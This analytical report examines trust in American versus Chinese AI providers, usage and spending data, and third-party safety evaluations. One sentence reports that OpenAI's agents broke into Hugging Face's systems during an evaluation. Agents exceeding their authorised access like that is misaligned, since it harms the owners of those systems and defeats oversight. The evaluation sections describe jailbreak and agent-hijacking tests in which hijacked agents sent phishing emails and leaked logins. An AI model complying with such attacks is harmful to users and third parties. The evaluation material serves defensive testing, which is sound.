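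| Training data | A limited amount from public sources | A large amount from public sources | +0.43 |
| Reliability | AI works in standard environments | AI also works in a variety of complex environments | +0.14 |

A company with the worst version of every attribute would score about 2.9 points, and one with the best-rated version of every attribute would score about 7.4. Transparency and benevolence account for roughly three-quarters of that difference. In a second task, participants compared two companies that each had one strength, and 80% of the time they trusted the one with full explanations more than the one with the widest-ranging technology.

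Prissé and colleagues infer that people care little about technical performance and assume that the technology will be good enough for them. The wording of the statements may explain part of this. Even the worst company's AI worked in standard environments, so no participant saw a company whose product failed. "Reliability" meant how many situations the AI could handle, not how often it made mistakes or leaked data. If one version had described a system that gave wrong answers a third of the time, performance might well have mattered most.

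The result for transparency is a little worrying if we want trust to follow safety. Participants read only that the company provides explanations, not the explanations themselves, yet this raised their ratings more than anything else did. A careless company can publish a long explanation of its technology as easily as a careful one. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may expect experts to read the explanations and warn everyone else of problems. That would be reasonable if the explanations were detailed enough to check, but the statements didn't specify how detailed they were.

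### Putting a price on an attribute

Ratings of trust don't show what people would give up for a provider they trust more. In a discrete choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, participants repeatedly choose between products whose attributes, including the price, vary at random. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each attribute pushes people towards a product. The standard model is the conditional logit, in which each product has a score:

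V = (coefficient of attribute 1 × attribute 1) + … + (price coefficient × price)

When someone chooses between products A and B, the probability that they choose A is e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B)), where V is a product's score. If the scores are equal, each product has a 50% chance of being chosen.

Suppose that researchers varied only a chatbot's country and its monthly price. They estimate a coefficient of 0.6 for being American rather than Chinese and −0.1 for each extra dollar. These numbers are invented. At the same price, the American chatbot scores 0.6 higher, and about 65% of people choose it. If it costs $6 more, the price takes away exactly the 0.6 that the label adds, and the choice is even. That $6 is the willingness to pay for the label:

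willingness to pay = attribute's coefficient ÷ size of the price coefficient = 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = $6 a month

If the American chatbot costs $10 more than the Chinese one, its score is 0.4 lower and only about 40% choose it. The $6 estimate is for the group as a whole, so it could mean that nearly everyone has a mild preference, or that a few people would pay a great deal extra and the rest nothing extra.

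*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) used a choice experiment to estimate how much users value privacy. In June 2026, 1,999 American users of AI assistants each made six choices between two hypothetical plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether people at the company would review conversations, whether the company would train its models on them, and whether answers would contain sponsored content. Users valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored content at $6.46, and keeping their conversations out of training at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

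The respondents didn't spend real money, and people tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. The three values add up to more than $20 a month, yet only 18% of the respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The order of the values is probably more reliable than the amounts. It suggests that users want to know who can read their conversations, which depends mostly on the host. Zou didn't vary the provider or its country, so the study can't show how much users would pay for either.

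Two other teams have publicly registered plans for choice experiments on AI assistants. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) planned to have about 5,000 American adults make ten choices each between assistants that differ in provider, performance, access and monthly price. Half the participants would also see an assistant from the public sector. All the private options are ChatGPT or Gemini, so the experiment could show what people would pay for a public provider over a private one, but not for an American provider over a foreign one.

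*How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?* (Benedetti and Blasco, 2026) describes a similar experiment designed for 2,310 students in six European countries. The chatbot plans vary in price, accuracy, data storage and privacy, usage limits, and other features, but not in provider. Both teams scheduled their data collection for the first half of 2026, and neither registry entry reports results.

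### How strong the causal evidence is for each sign

The causal evidence is strongest for nationality, because Liu and colleagues randomly varied a chatbot's stated origin and Tran and colleagues randomly varied the data recipient's location. The effects were small or undetectable. But neither team asked people to choose a provider, so a country label could matter more to buyers than these results suggest.

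Price comes second. In Zou's experiment, each extra dollar lowered the chance that someone chose a plan by about one percentage point, and respondents named price as the main reason for 38% of their choices. This is good evidence about stated choices, but not about trust. Buyers might take a very low price as a warning that the provider cuts corners or makes its money from their data. To test this, researchers would need to show people the same assistant at different prices and ask how much they trust it.

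There is only indirect evidence on whether openness affects trust. Prissé and colleagues found that people trust a company more if it explains its technology, but a company can explain its model without releasing the weights, and vice versa. None of these experiments varied whether people could download the model, so the effect of open weights on trust appears to be untested.

The effect of a provider's track record appears to be untested too. The nearest evidence is a correlation in Zou's survey. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Zou describes this as trust earned through use, but also notes that people who already trust an assistant may be more likely to take it up. Researchers could easily run a proper test by describing the same provider to all participants and telling a random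 half that it leaked customer data last year.

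## Usage data: what people and companies choose

People outside China say in polls that they trust Chinese AI less than American AI. Yet Chinese models process more than half of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models. Companies still pay American developers far more, so which country leads depends on whether one measures text, downloads, money or customers.

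### Traffic on a marketplace

OpenRouter offers models from dozens of developers through a single connection, so users can easily switch between them. It publishes how many tokens, or small pieces of text, each model processes. A million tokens make roughly 750,000 words.

An earlier study of the platform, Aubakirova's *State of AI*, covered 100 trillion tokens. It found that the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% at times in 2025 and averaged 13% that year, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (2025).

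The share has risen a lot since then. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens, about 31 times as many. Open-weight models from all countries processed 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

Some of those models are American, so the Chinese share is lower. In the week to 22 November, six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026)). The whole platform processed 210 trillion tokens, so Chinese models had at least 53%. Their exact share is unclear because the remaining 80 trillion went to less popular models from various countries. A single DeepSeek model processed 65 trillion tokens, so much of the Chinese share comes from one product.

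American companies on the platform have followed the same trend. Quartz (2026) reported in July that they sent 4.5% of their tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025, but more than 30% in every week from 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives higher figures, including an estimate of 63% for the first week of July. The two reports may define an American company differently, but either way the share multiplied several times.

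Tokens are a poor measure of how many people chose a model, because one developer who leaves an AI agent running overnight can use more tokens than hundreds of people asking questions. An agent sends its earlier instructions and files back to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, agents made 21% of requests on OpenRouter but used 79% of tokens.

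OpenRouter's figures also miss most of the market. According to Yicai Global, they exclude access bought directly from developers, cloud platforms, models on companies' own servers, and consumer apps and websites. These gaps probably make American models look less popular than they are, because a developer looking for the cheapest model has more reason to use OpenRouter than a ChatGPT subscriber or a firm with an Anthropic contract does. The figures also leave out the many people in China who use domestic chatbot apps.

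### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for downloading open-weight models. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads in total, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. Of the new models that developers made in February 2026 by training an existing one further, 70% started from a Chinese model.

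This comparison covers only open-weight models. It leaves out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the most popular American products, because nobody can download the models behind them.

A download also doesn't show that anyone is using the model. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, including requests from automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same files. But a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers may count only once. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, make up about three-quarters of the downloads, and few of these models would be serious alternatives to a leading American chatbot.

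Other counts give different results. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of the past year's downloads at 41%. But about half of the platform's downloads are of models by individuals or groups with no clear home country, whereas Lambert and Brand track models from established organisations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal data, which removes duplicate downloads, because the public counts are less precise.

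Alibaba says people have made more than 300,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). Constellation Research quotes a lower count of 151,448 from an August Hugging Face report. Even that is 2.6 times the figure for Meta's models, so Qwen's lead doesn't depend on Alibaba's count.

### What companies pay for

Spending data show the opposite pattern. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), from an American investment firm, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on direct access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Open-source models account for 19% of usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. That 4% includes American open models, so the Chinese share must be smaller. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in such a result, but other sources also show a large gap between usage and spending.

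One of them is Vercel (2026), a company that gives web developers access to many models through a gateway of its own.

| Customers | Open-weight share of usage | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | 78% | About a quarter |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | Just under 4% |
| Enterprises, 2026 | 19% | 4% |

From the first two rows, one can estimate how much cheaper open-weight models are in practice. On Vercel, they took 4% of the money for 29% of the tokens, and closed models took 96% of the money for 71% of the tokens:

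relative price = (4 ÷ 29) ÷ (96 ÷ 71) ≈ 0.10

An average open-weight token therefore cost about a tenth as much as a closed one. The ratio on OpenRouter is nearly the same. A company that sends three-quarters of its tokens to open-weight models at this price would still spend about 77% of its budget on closed ones, so it could truthfully say it relies mainly on either kind, depending on whether it counts tokens or spending.

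Counting customers avoids both problems. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for American businesses, records which AI companies its customers pay. Its economist Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI in October 2026. Far fewer paid for platforms that give access to open-weight and Chinese models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that the share of AI-spending businesses paying for these platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

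Ramp's data cover only American businesses and don't capture employees' use of free chatbots or free downloaded models. Still, they clearly show that the typical American business that pays for AI pays an American developer. The heavy use of Chinese models comes from a fairly small group of companies with a lot of text to process.

### Price

Prices differ greatly. The table shows what developers charged for a million output tokens in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

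| Model | Developer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | Anthropic (United States) | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | $0.87 |

Input prices matter more for agents, because about 99% of the tokens they use are text the model reads. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5.00, according to Park. *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (SnipVote, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had since cut their prices roughly in half by early November. At half its earlier price, GPT-5.5 would still cost about 18 times as much per input token as DeepSeek V4 Flash did.

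Many companies say they switched to save money. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says this saves millions (The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*). The cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM.

But low prices alone didn't win open models most of the traffic. Tunguz (2025) noted in December that they had held a fairly steady 22–25% of OpenRouter's traffic over the previous year, apart from a brief rise to 35%, although they were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed models.

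OpenRouter attributes the change in 2026 to open-weight models becoming good enough to work as agents, and to agents using so much text that small price differences added up to large bills. Token prices support this explanation. In early January, tokens used by agents cost slightly more on average than those used by people, and by November they cost less than a third as much. Part of the fall may come from better storage rather than a switch to cheaper models, because agents reread a lot of stored text, for which developers charge less.

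Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens continued to rise even after the American price cuts, from 73% in the week of 9 November to 78% two weeks later. Chinese developers were releasing new models and changing their own prices in the same months, so the effect of the American cuts is hard to isolate. Still, the rise suggests that buyers respond more to whether a model is good enough and much cheaper than to modest changes in price.

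The way companies pay for AI has probably affected their choices too. Several American developers replaced flat subscriptions with charges per token, so customers could see what each task cost. DigitalToday reported in June that Amazon, Cisco, Uber, Walmart and Meta had since begun to cap AI use or steer employees towards cheaper models.

Buyers also try to save money when they choose among American models. Fable 5 was widely considered the most advanced model on the market in the summer, but it made up only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic. They mostly chose Anthropic's cheaper models, so preferring low prices doesn't imply any attitude to China.

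### Openness and rebranded models

Openness is hard to separate from price, because anyone may run an open-weight model and many hosts compete to offer it cheaply. Nolan mentions other reasons for companies to want one: they can train it further for their own purposes, and they have more assurance that a developer won't use their data to build a competing product.

Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to make a model for reviewing documents, a task it had previously used Claude for. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Both companies said publicly which model they had built on, but Cursor didn't disclose at first that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

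Two out of three is not a reliable estimate of how often companies tell their customers. A rebranded model becomes known only if the company announces its origin or someone discovers it, so any such list leaves out companies that said nothing and were not found out. Hugging Face's figures don't solve this problem, because they cover only derivatives published there, and a company doesn't need to publish a model to use it in its own product.

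Even if a company has announced where its product's model comes from, some users may not know. A junior lawyer whose firm subscribes to Harvey may never have heard of Moonshot. Ramp would record the firm's payment as going to Harvey, an American company. Spending data can therefore understate how widely people use Chinese models, and the users it misses are the least likely to have considered the model's nationality.

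### Nationality

Lambert and Brand provide some evidence that American open-weight models have an advantage over equally good Chinese ones, which is what we'd expect if American buyers avoided Chinese models because of their nationality. They compared each model's downloads with a benchmark for its size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 fell well below it. All four are free to download, so the price of the weights can't explain the difference. But the American models could also be more popular because OpenAI is famous, or because they are easier to run on ordinary hardware.

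On OpenRouter, by contrast, being American and free was not enough to put Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra near the top of the rankings. In one week in early December 2026, when the platform offered it for free, the model processed 4.6 trillion tokens, compared with 77.8 trillion for DeepSeek's most popular model (OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*). Seven of the ten most-used models were Chinese. DeepSeek's model may be better suited to what developers do, and free access often comes with limits.

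A model's nationality seems to influence where companies run it more than whether they use it. Some American users run Chinese models on their own machines, but many pay hosts to run them so that the data stay in the United States, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026). Keeping the data there is a reasonable response to worries about Chinese data laws, but it does not change the model's trained behaviour. Moonshot is in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 on their clouds. If they agree, their cloud customers could use a Chinese model without adding a supplier.

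Government bans single out a provider on a known date, so a researcher could compare DeepSeek's use in a country before and after a ban with its use in a similar country that had none. OpenRouter's and Ramp's figures are poorly suited to this comparison. Official restrictions often concern government devices or critical systems, as NÚKIB's warning does, while OpenRouter mostly serves developers and Ramp's data come from private American businesses.

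The result would also be hard to interpret. If civil servants stopped using DeepSeek after a ban, they might be following the rules while still trusting DeepSeek. Use among people the ban didn't cover would be more informative, because they could still choose. If they also left, the ban probably worked as a warning. Because many hosts offer DeepSeek's open-weight models, researchers would need to check whether people had stopped using the models or only DeepSeek's own website and app.

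### Track record

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI's business since then offers a rough test of whether a publicised incident drives customers away. The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI rose about 0.2 percentage points in July, to 39.7%, and reached 40.6% by October. In October, spending on OpenAI's tokens grew 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's.

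OpenAI might still have grown faster without the incident. Anthropic gained 1.3 points between July and October, while OpenAI gained 0.9. If OpenAI would otherwise have gained as much as Anthropic, the incident reduced its share by 0.4 points, or about one in a hundred of its business customers. A difference that small could easily have other causes, so the data rule out a large loss of customers but leave a small one possible.

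These figures also can't show whether companies became more careful. A business that kept its OpenAI subscription but stopped giving agents access to its servers would still count as a customer. And they don't cover consumers, who can leave more easily than a company that has built its software around one provider.

A poor public reputation doesn't seem to deter business customers much either. xAI had the lowest net trust of the nine leading AI brands that Morning Consult ranked in the United States. Yet 6.3% of Ramp's customers paid the company, now called SpaceXAI, in October. That was up 2.2 percentage points from a month earlier, the fastest growth of any AI company. Kharazian credits its coding product and a popular agent. But the people who choose software for companies may think better of xAI than most Americans do.

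### Rising use and falling trust

American consumers show a similar gap between trust and use. Laughlin reports that the share of adults who say they use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust in ten AI brands rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026, which was still above its starting level. Trust and use therefore moved in opposite directions for only about six months.

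The average gives every brand equal weight, which also helps explain its fall. Gemini gained six points of net trust over the year to April, while Perplexity and xAI each lost more than five. A person who uses Gemini, likes it more than before and has read bad things about xAI would contribute to both trends.

The new users and the people who lost trust may also be different people. In May 2026, 36% of Americans said they didn't trust AI at all, nine points more than the previous August, and they could in principle all be among the 51% who don't use chatbots. But another 27% trusted AI only a little, so 63% had little or no trust. Since 49% use chatbots, and 63 and 49 add up to 112, at least 12% of adults must both use chatbots and have little or no trust in AI. That is about a quarter of all users, and the true figure is probably higher. This estimate is approximate because the trust and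 usage figures come from different surveys.

Habit can explain why existing users stay, but it hardly explains why so many new ones started. Defaults, such as a chatbot that comes with a phone or a search engine, could bring in new users but don't seem to be necessary. In Japan, the shares of people using ChatGPT and Gemini each rose by about 15.5 percentage points in the year to April 2026, although only Gemini comes from the company behind Google Search. Trust in both also rose, so the American pattern isn't universal.

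Employers choose the AI provider for some people. When Thomson Reuters replaced Claude with a model built on Qwen for document review, its staff and customers presumably had little say. But the surveys of chatbot use don't separate people who use a chatbot because their employer wants them to from those who decided for themselves.

Distrust that is too weak to act on probably explains more. Many Americans have no opinion of the leading AI brands, and Laughlin warns that existing opinions aren't yet firm. Americans also trust themselves more than AI companies to use AI responsibly, with net scores of +16 and −14 in a Morning Consult survey. Someone who thinks they can spot a bad answer, and that a bad answer would do little harm, can reasonably use a product from a company they distrust.

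That reasoning works less well for protecting data than for judging answers. DoorDash, the food delivery company, says it gives "lower-level work" to Kimi, and many companies seem to save expensive models for difficult tasks. But an easy task can still involve sensitive material. Any recent model can sort a client's bank statements, and the accountants would notice a misfiled one, but they would be much less likely to notice if the host kept a copy.

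## Tests of safeguards against misuse

Buyers seem to care more about price and performance than about a provider's country. Whether the country predicts safety is a separate question. Researchers have tested one part of it, how readily a model helps people do harm, by requesting help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and counting how often the model complies. They make the requests plainly at first, then repeat them with known jailbreaks. A model that refuses only the plain requests will stop a casual user but not a determined one.

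A model's refusals mostly protect people other than its user. The accountants won't ask for help making a weapon, so refusals do little for them unless they use the model in a public chatbot on their website. Hijacking threatens them directly. Some evaluators test both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it resists hijacking.

### How testers score the answers

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, describes a cyber test of 30 requests, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. CAISI first makes the requests without a jailbreak, then tries 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reports the results for the most effective one. Other AI models grade whether each answer fully complies.

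CAISI also measures how much relevant detail the answers contain, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless. In biology, it doesn't check whether the details are correct, so a confident but wrong answer counts against a model as much as a dangerous one. With only 30 cyber requests, each answer changes a model's score by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

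A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test like this, so some testers add harmless questions. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity research group SecureBio, describes 542 prompts that range from the most dangerous topics to ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

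### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI, which is part of NIST, published its first large comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

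Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their users' tasks. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because it could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%, and a firm would worry much more about the first.

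One of the American models, gpt-oss, has open weights, meaning anyone can download it, so it can help separate the effect of a model's country of origin from the effect of open weights. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the American models complied with 5–12% of jailbroken requests. If that range includes gpt-oss, it resisted jailbreaks about as well as the closed American models, and open weights alone can't explain DeepSeek's result.

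CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In a later evaluation, CAISI (2025) defines a model's score as the average percentage of the party's talking points that it agrees with when it answers a set of questions. Someone has to decide which claims to include, and a claim can mislead without being false, so this score involves more judgement than a count of refusals. It also measures a different kind of risk, that an honest user will get a slanted answer to an ordinary question without anyone attacking the model. That would matter a lot to a school but very little to a firm that summarises tax files.

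CAISI's evaluation is strong evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak in 2025. It is much weaker evidence about Chinese developers in general, and weaker still about all foreign developers, because DeepSeek was the only foreign company CAISI had tested. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, drew a broader conclusion, saying the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

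### GLM-5.2 in 2026

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model in June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

| What CAISI tried | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with the best public jailbreak |
| Ten tasks in developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws) | Refused none |
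| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than the American models, and fewer than the other Chinese ones |
| Public hijacking attacks | Never gave in |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other. CAISI's explanation is that the malicious requests state a bad purpose and the exploit tasks don't, so GLM-5.2 apparently reacts more to how a request is worded than to what it would produce. An attacker can leave out the purpose. But security professionals also write exploits, to show that a flaw is real, and a model that always refused would be less useful to them. How much a model should help with this work is a matter of judgement, whereas few people would defend helping with an openly malicious request.

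Ten tasks is also a small sample. If GLM-5.2 refused a quarter of such tasks, it would still refuse none in a set of ten about 6% of the time. So the result shows that refusals are uncommon, but not that they never happen. The tasks were also alike, since all came from a benchmark of flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

In biology, GLM-5.2 gave more answers than the American models, and its answers were more detailed. Jailbreaks didn't help attackers much, though, and often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed in both cyber and biology.

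The hijacking results matter most to the accountants. CAISI had GLM-5.2 work as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. It planted instructions for four malicious tasks in each of these places, for a total of 12 combinations. For each combination, it tried 31 public attacks on the model in practice scenarios, then used the most effective one in new scenarios. GLM-5.2 never followed the attacker's instructions in the new scenarios. A buyer who had read about DeepSeek in 2025 and concluded that Chinese models are easy to hijack would have been wrong about this one.

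The tailored attacks are a harder test because an automated system keeps revising them until one works. CAISI ran them for only one malicious task in one setting, five times per model. GLM-5.2's lead over other open-weight models and its deficit against the closed American models are therefore less certain than its clean record against public attacks.

Z.ai did not publish any results on safeguards or hijacking, so a customer in June would have had to guess how the model performed on either. The assessment also soon became dated, because Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, in August, according to NIST.

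### A product against a component

CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. It used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, with the system-level safeguards that the public gets. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. The safeguard and hijacking tests therefore compared complete American products with Chinese models alone. CAISI acknowledges that tests of the Chinese developers' own services might have given different results.

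Separating the effect of the country from the effect of the filters would also take evidence on American models without filters and on Chinese models running on their developers' own services. Some evidence of each kind exists.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much filters can matter for an American model. SecureBio tested several variants of OpenAI's model before its release in November 2026. With full safeguards, every variant refused all requests in a test about evading biological screening, but an early variant without the biological filters rarely refused them. If CAISI had tested that variant the way it tested GLM-5.2, an American model would have looked very weak on this task. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the filters. The weakness therefore came from the earlier version's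 training, and OpenAI could fix it within weeks.

The evidence on Chinese models comes from FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service. The model refused every direct harmful request but complied with 98–100% of jailbroken ones. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but with up to 99.4% of jailbroken ones.

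The DeepSeek result shows that whatever filters DeepSeek ran around its model hardly helped, so CAISI's tests of the bare weights probably didn't make DeepSeek look much worse than its customers would have found it. The same can't be assumed for Z.ai, whose service may have better filters.

The cleanest test would run one Chinese model with and without its provider's filter and change nothing else. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) came close by comparing Moonshot's own service with the same model on another company's servers. But Moonshot's service had a filter and let the model reason before answering, while the other setup had neither, so any difference between them could come from the reasoning rather than the filter.

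A model's settings can change test results a great deal. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a study of 15 closed models, found that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by 45 percentage points. A customer who uses Grok through another company's product may not know which setting that company chose.

### In defence of testing bare weights

CAISI has a good reason for testing the Chinese models without filters, because many people use them that way. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own server gets no filters unless they add them, and some hosts may not add any either.

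A malicious user who has the weights can remove the refusals the developer trained into the model. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Filters on Z.ai's website wouldn't change this, since an attacker would download the model instead. Artificial Analysis also tests open-weight models without filters, and tests closed models through their developers' services, because it wants to simulate what a motivated attacker could do.

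I find this defence convincing if the question is what an attacker can get hold of.

The gap is less convincing as evidence that Chinese developers train weaker safeguards, because it partly reflects a decision to release the weights. Anyone can also remove the refusals from an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

The accountants' third question is how the system they buy will behave. If they run the Chinese model in their own office, CAISI's results describe their situation well. If they use the European host, they need to ask which filters it runs. If they use the developer's website, CAISI's results may not apply at all.

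### Abilities, and changes after release

Since people can remove refusals, a developer that plans to release a model's weights might do better to limit what the model can do. In October 2026, Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much difference this made. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the model did about as well as one of Anthropic's June models at attacking three simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot's claim could still be true, because the model might have been better at hacking without the changes.

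*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in only one of ten attempts. Weak safeguards matter more in a more capable model, so two models with the same refusal rate can pose very different risks.

Providers can change closed products without telling anyone. SecureBio ran its biology test repeatedly on models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November 2026. Most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless questions to about 57%. That change made the product more useful, but another change could make it less safe. Downloaded models don't have this problem, but their developers can't repair the copies people already have.

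### Gray Swan's tracker

The American security company Gray Swan tests models from many developers on the same private questions. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports in early December 2026, and its chemical and biological tests cover 54 models each. The tracker also covers several other risks, including cheating. Gray Swan attacks each model with jailbreaks, some in a single message and some over a longer conversation, and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. These are the scores of three models released in November.

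| Developer | Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates look low, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

chance of a break = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

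After 50 attempts on the chemical test, this calculation gives about 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% for Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures and a provider may suspend their accounts. Still, the calculation helps explain why Gray Swan's figures are so much lower than FAR.AI's. Gray Swan averages over many attacks, most of which fail, while FAR.AI reports how often a few successful ones work. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that Gemini is 17 times as safe as DeepSeek.

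Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. In a contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Among the 24 models ranked, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest rate of successful attacks, at 0.3%, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 11.4%. Both developers are American, so a buyer who knew only that a model was American could have ended up with either one.

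### Differences within a country

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found an even wider spread among American models. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry. xAI's Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break in every field, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok.

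Public trust only partly matches this ranking. xAI was the least trusted brand in Morning Consult's poll of Americans, and its model's safeguards were the easiest to break in FAR.AI's test. But Gemini was the most trusted brand and came second to last in the test. Nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, whose model withstood the attacks.

European origin doesn't guarantee strong safeguards either. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* tested requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4 and 96% against Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. Both models are now old, but they came from the same period, so age doesn't explain the difference.

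### Whether the evaluator's nationality matters

CAISI has reasons to find fault with Chinese models. A White House plan directs it to evaluate them and look for "malign foreign influence". CAISI also belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose head used the DeepSeek results to promote American AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs safety benchmarks in China, has a similar conflict of interest because it belongs to the ministry responsible for China's technology industry.

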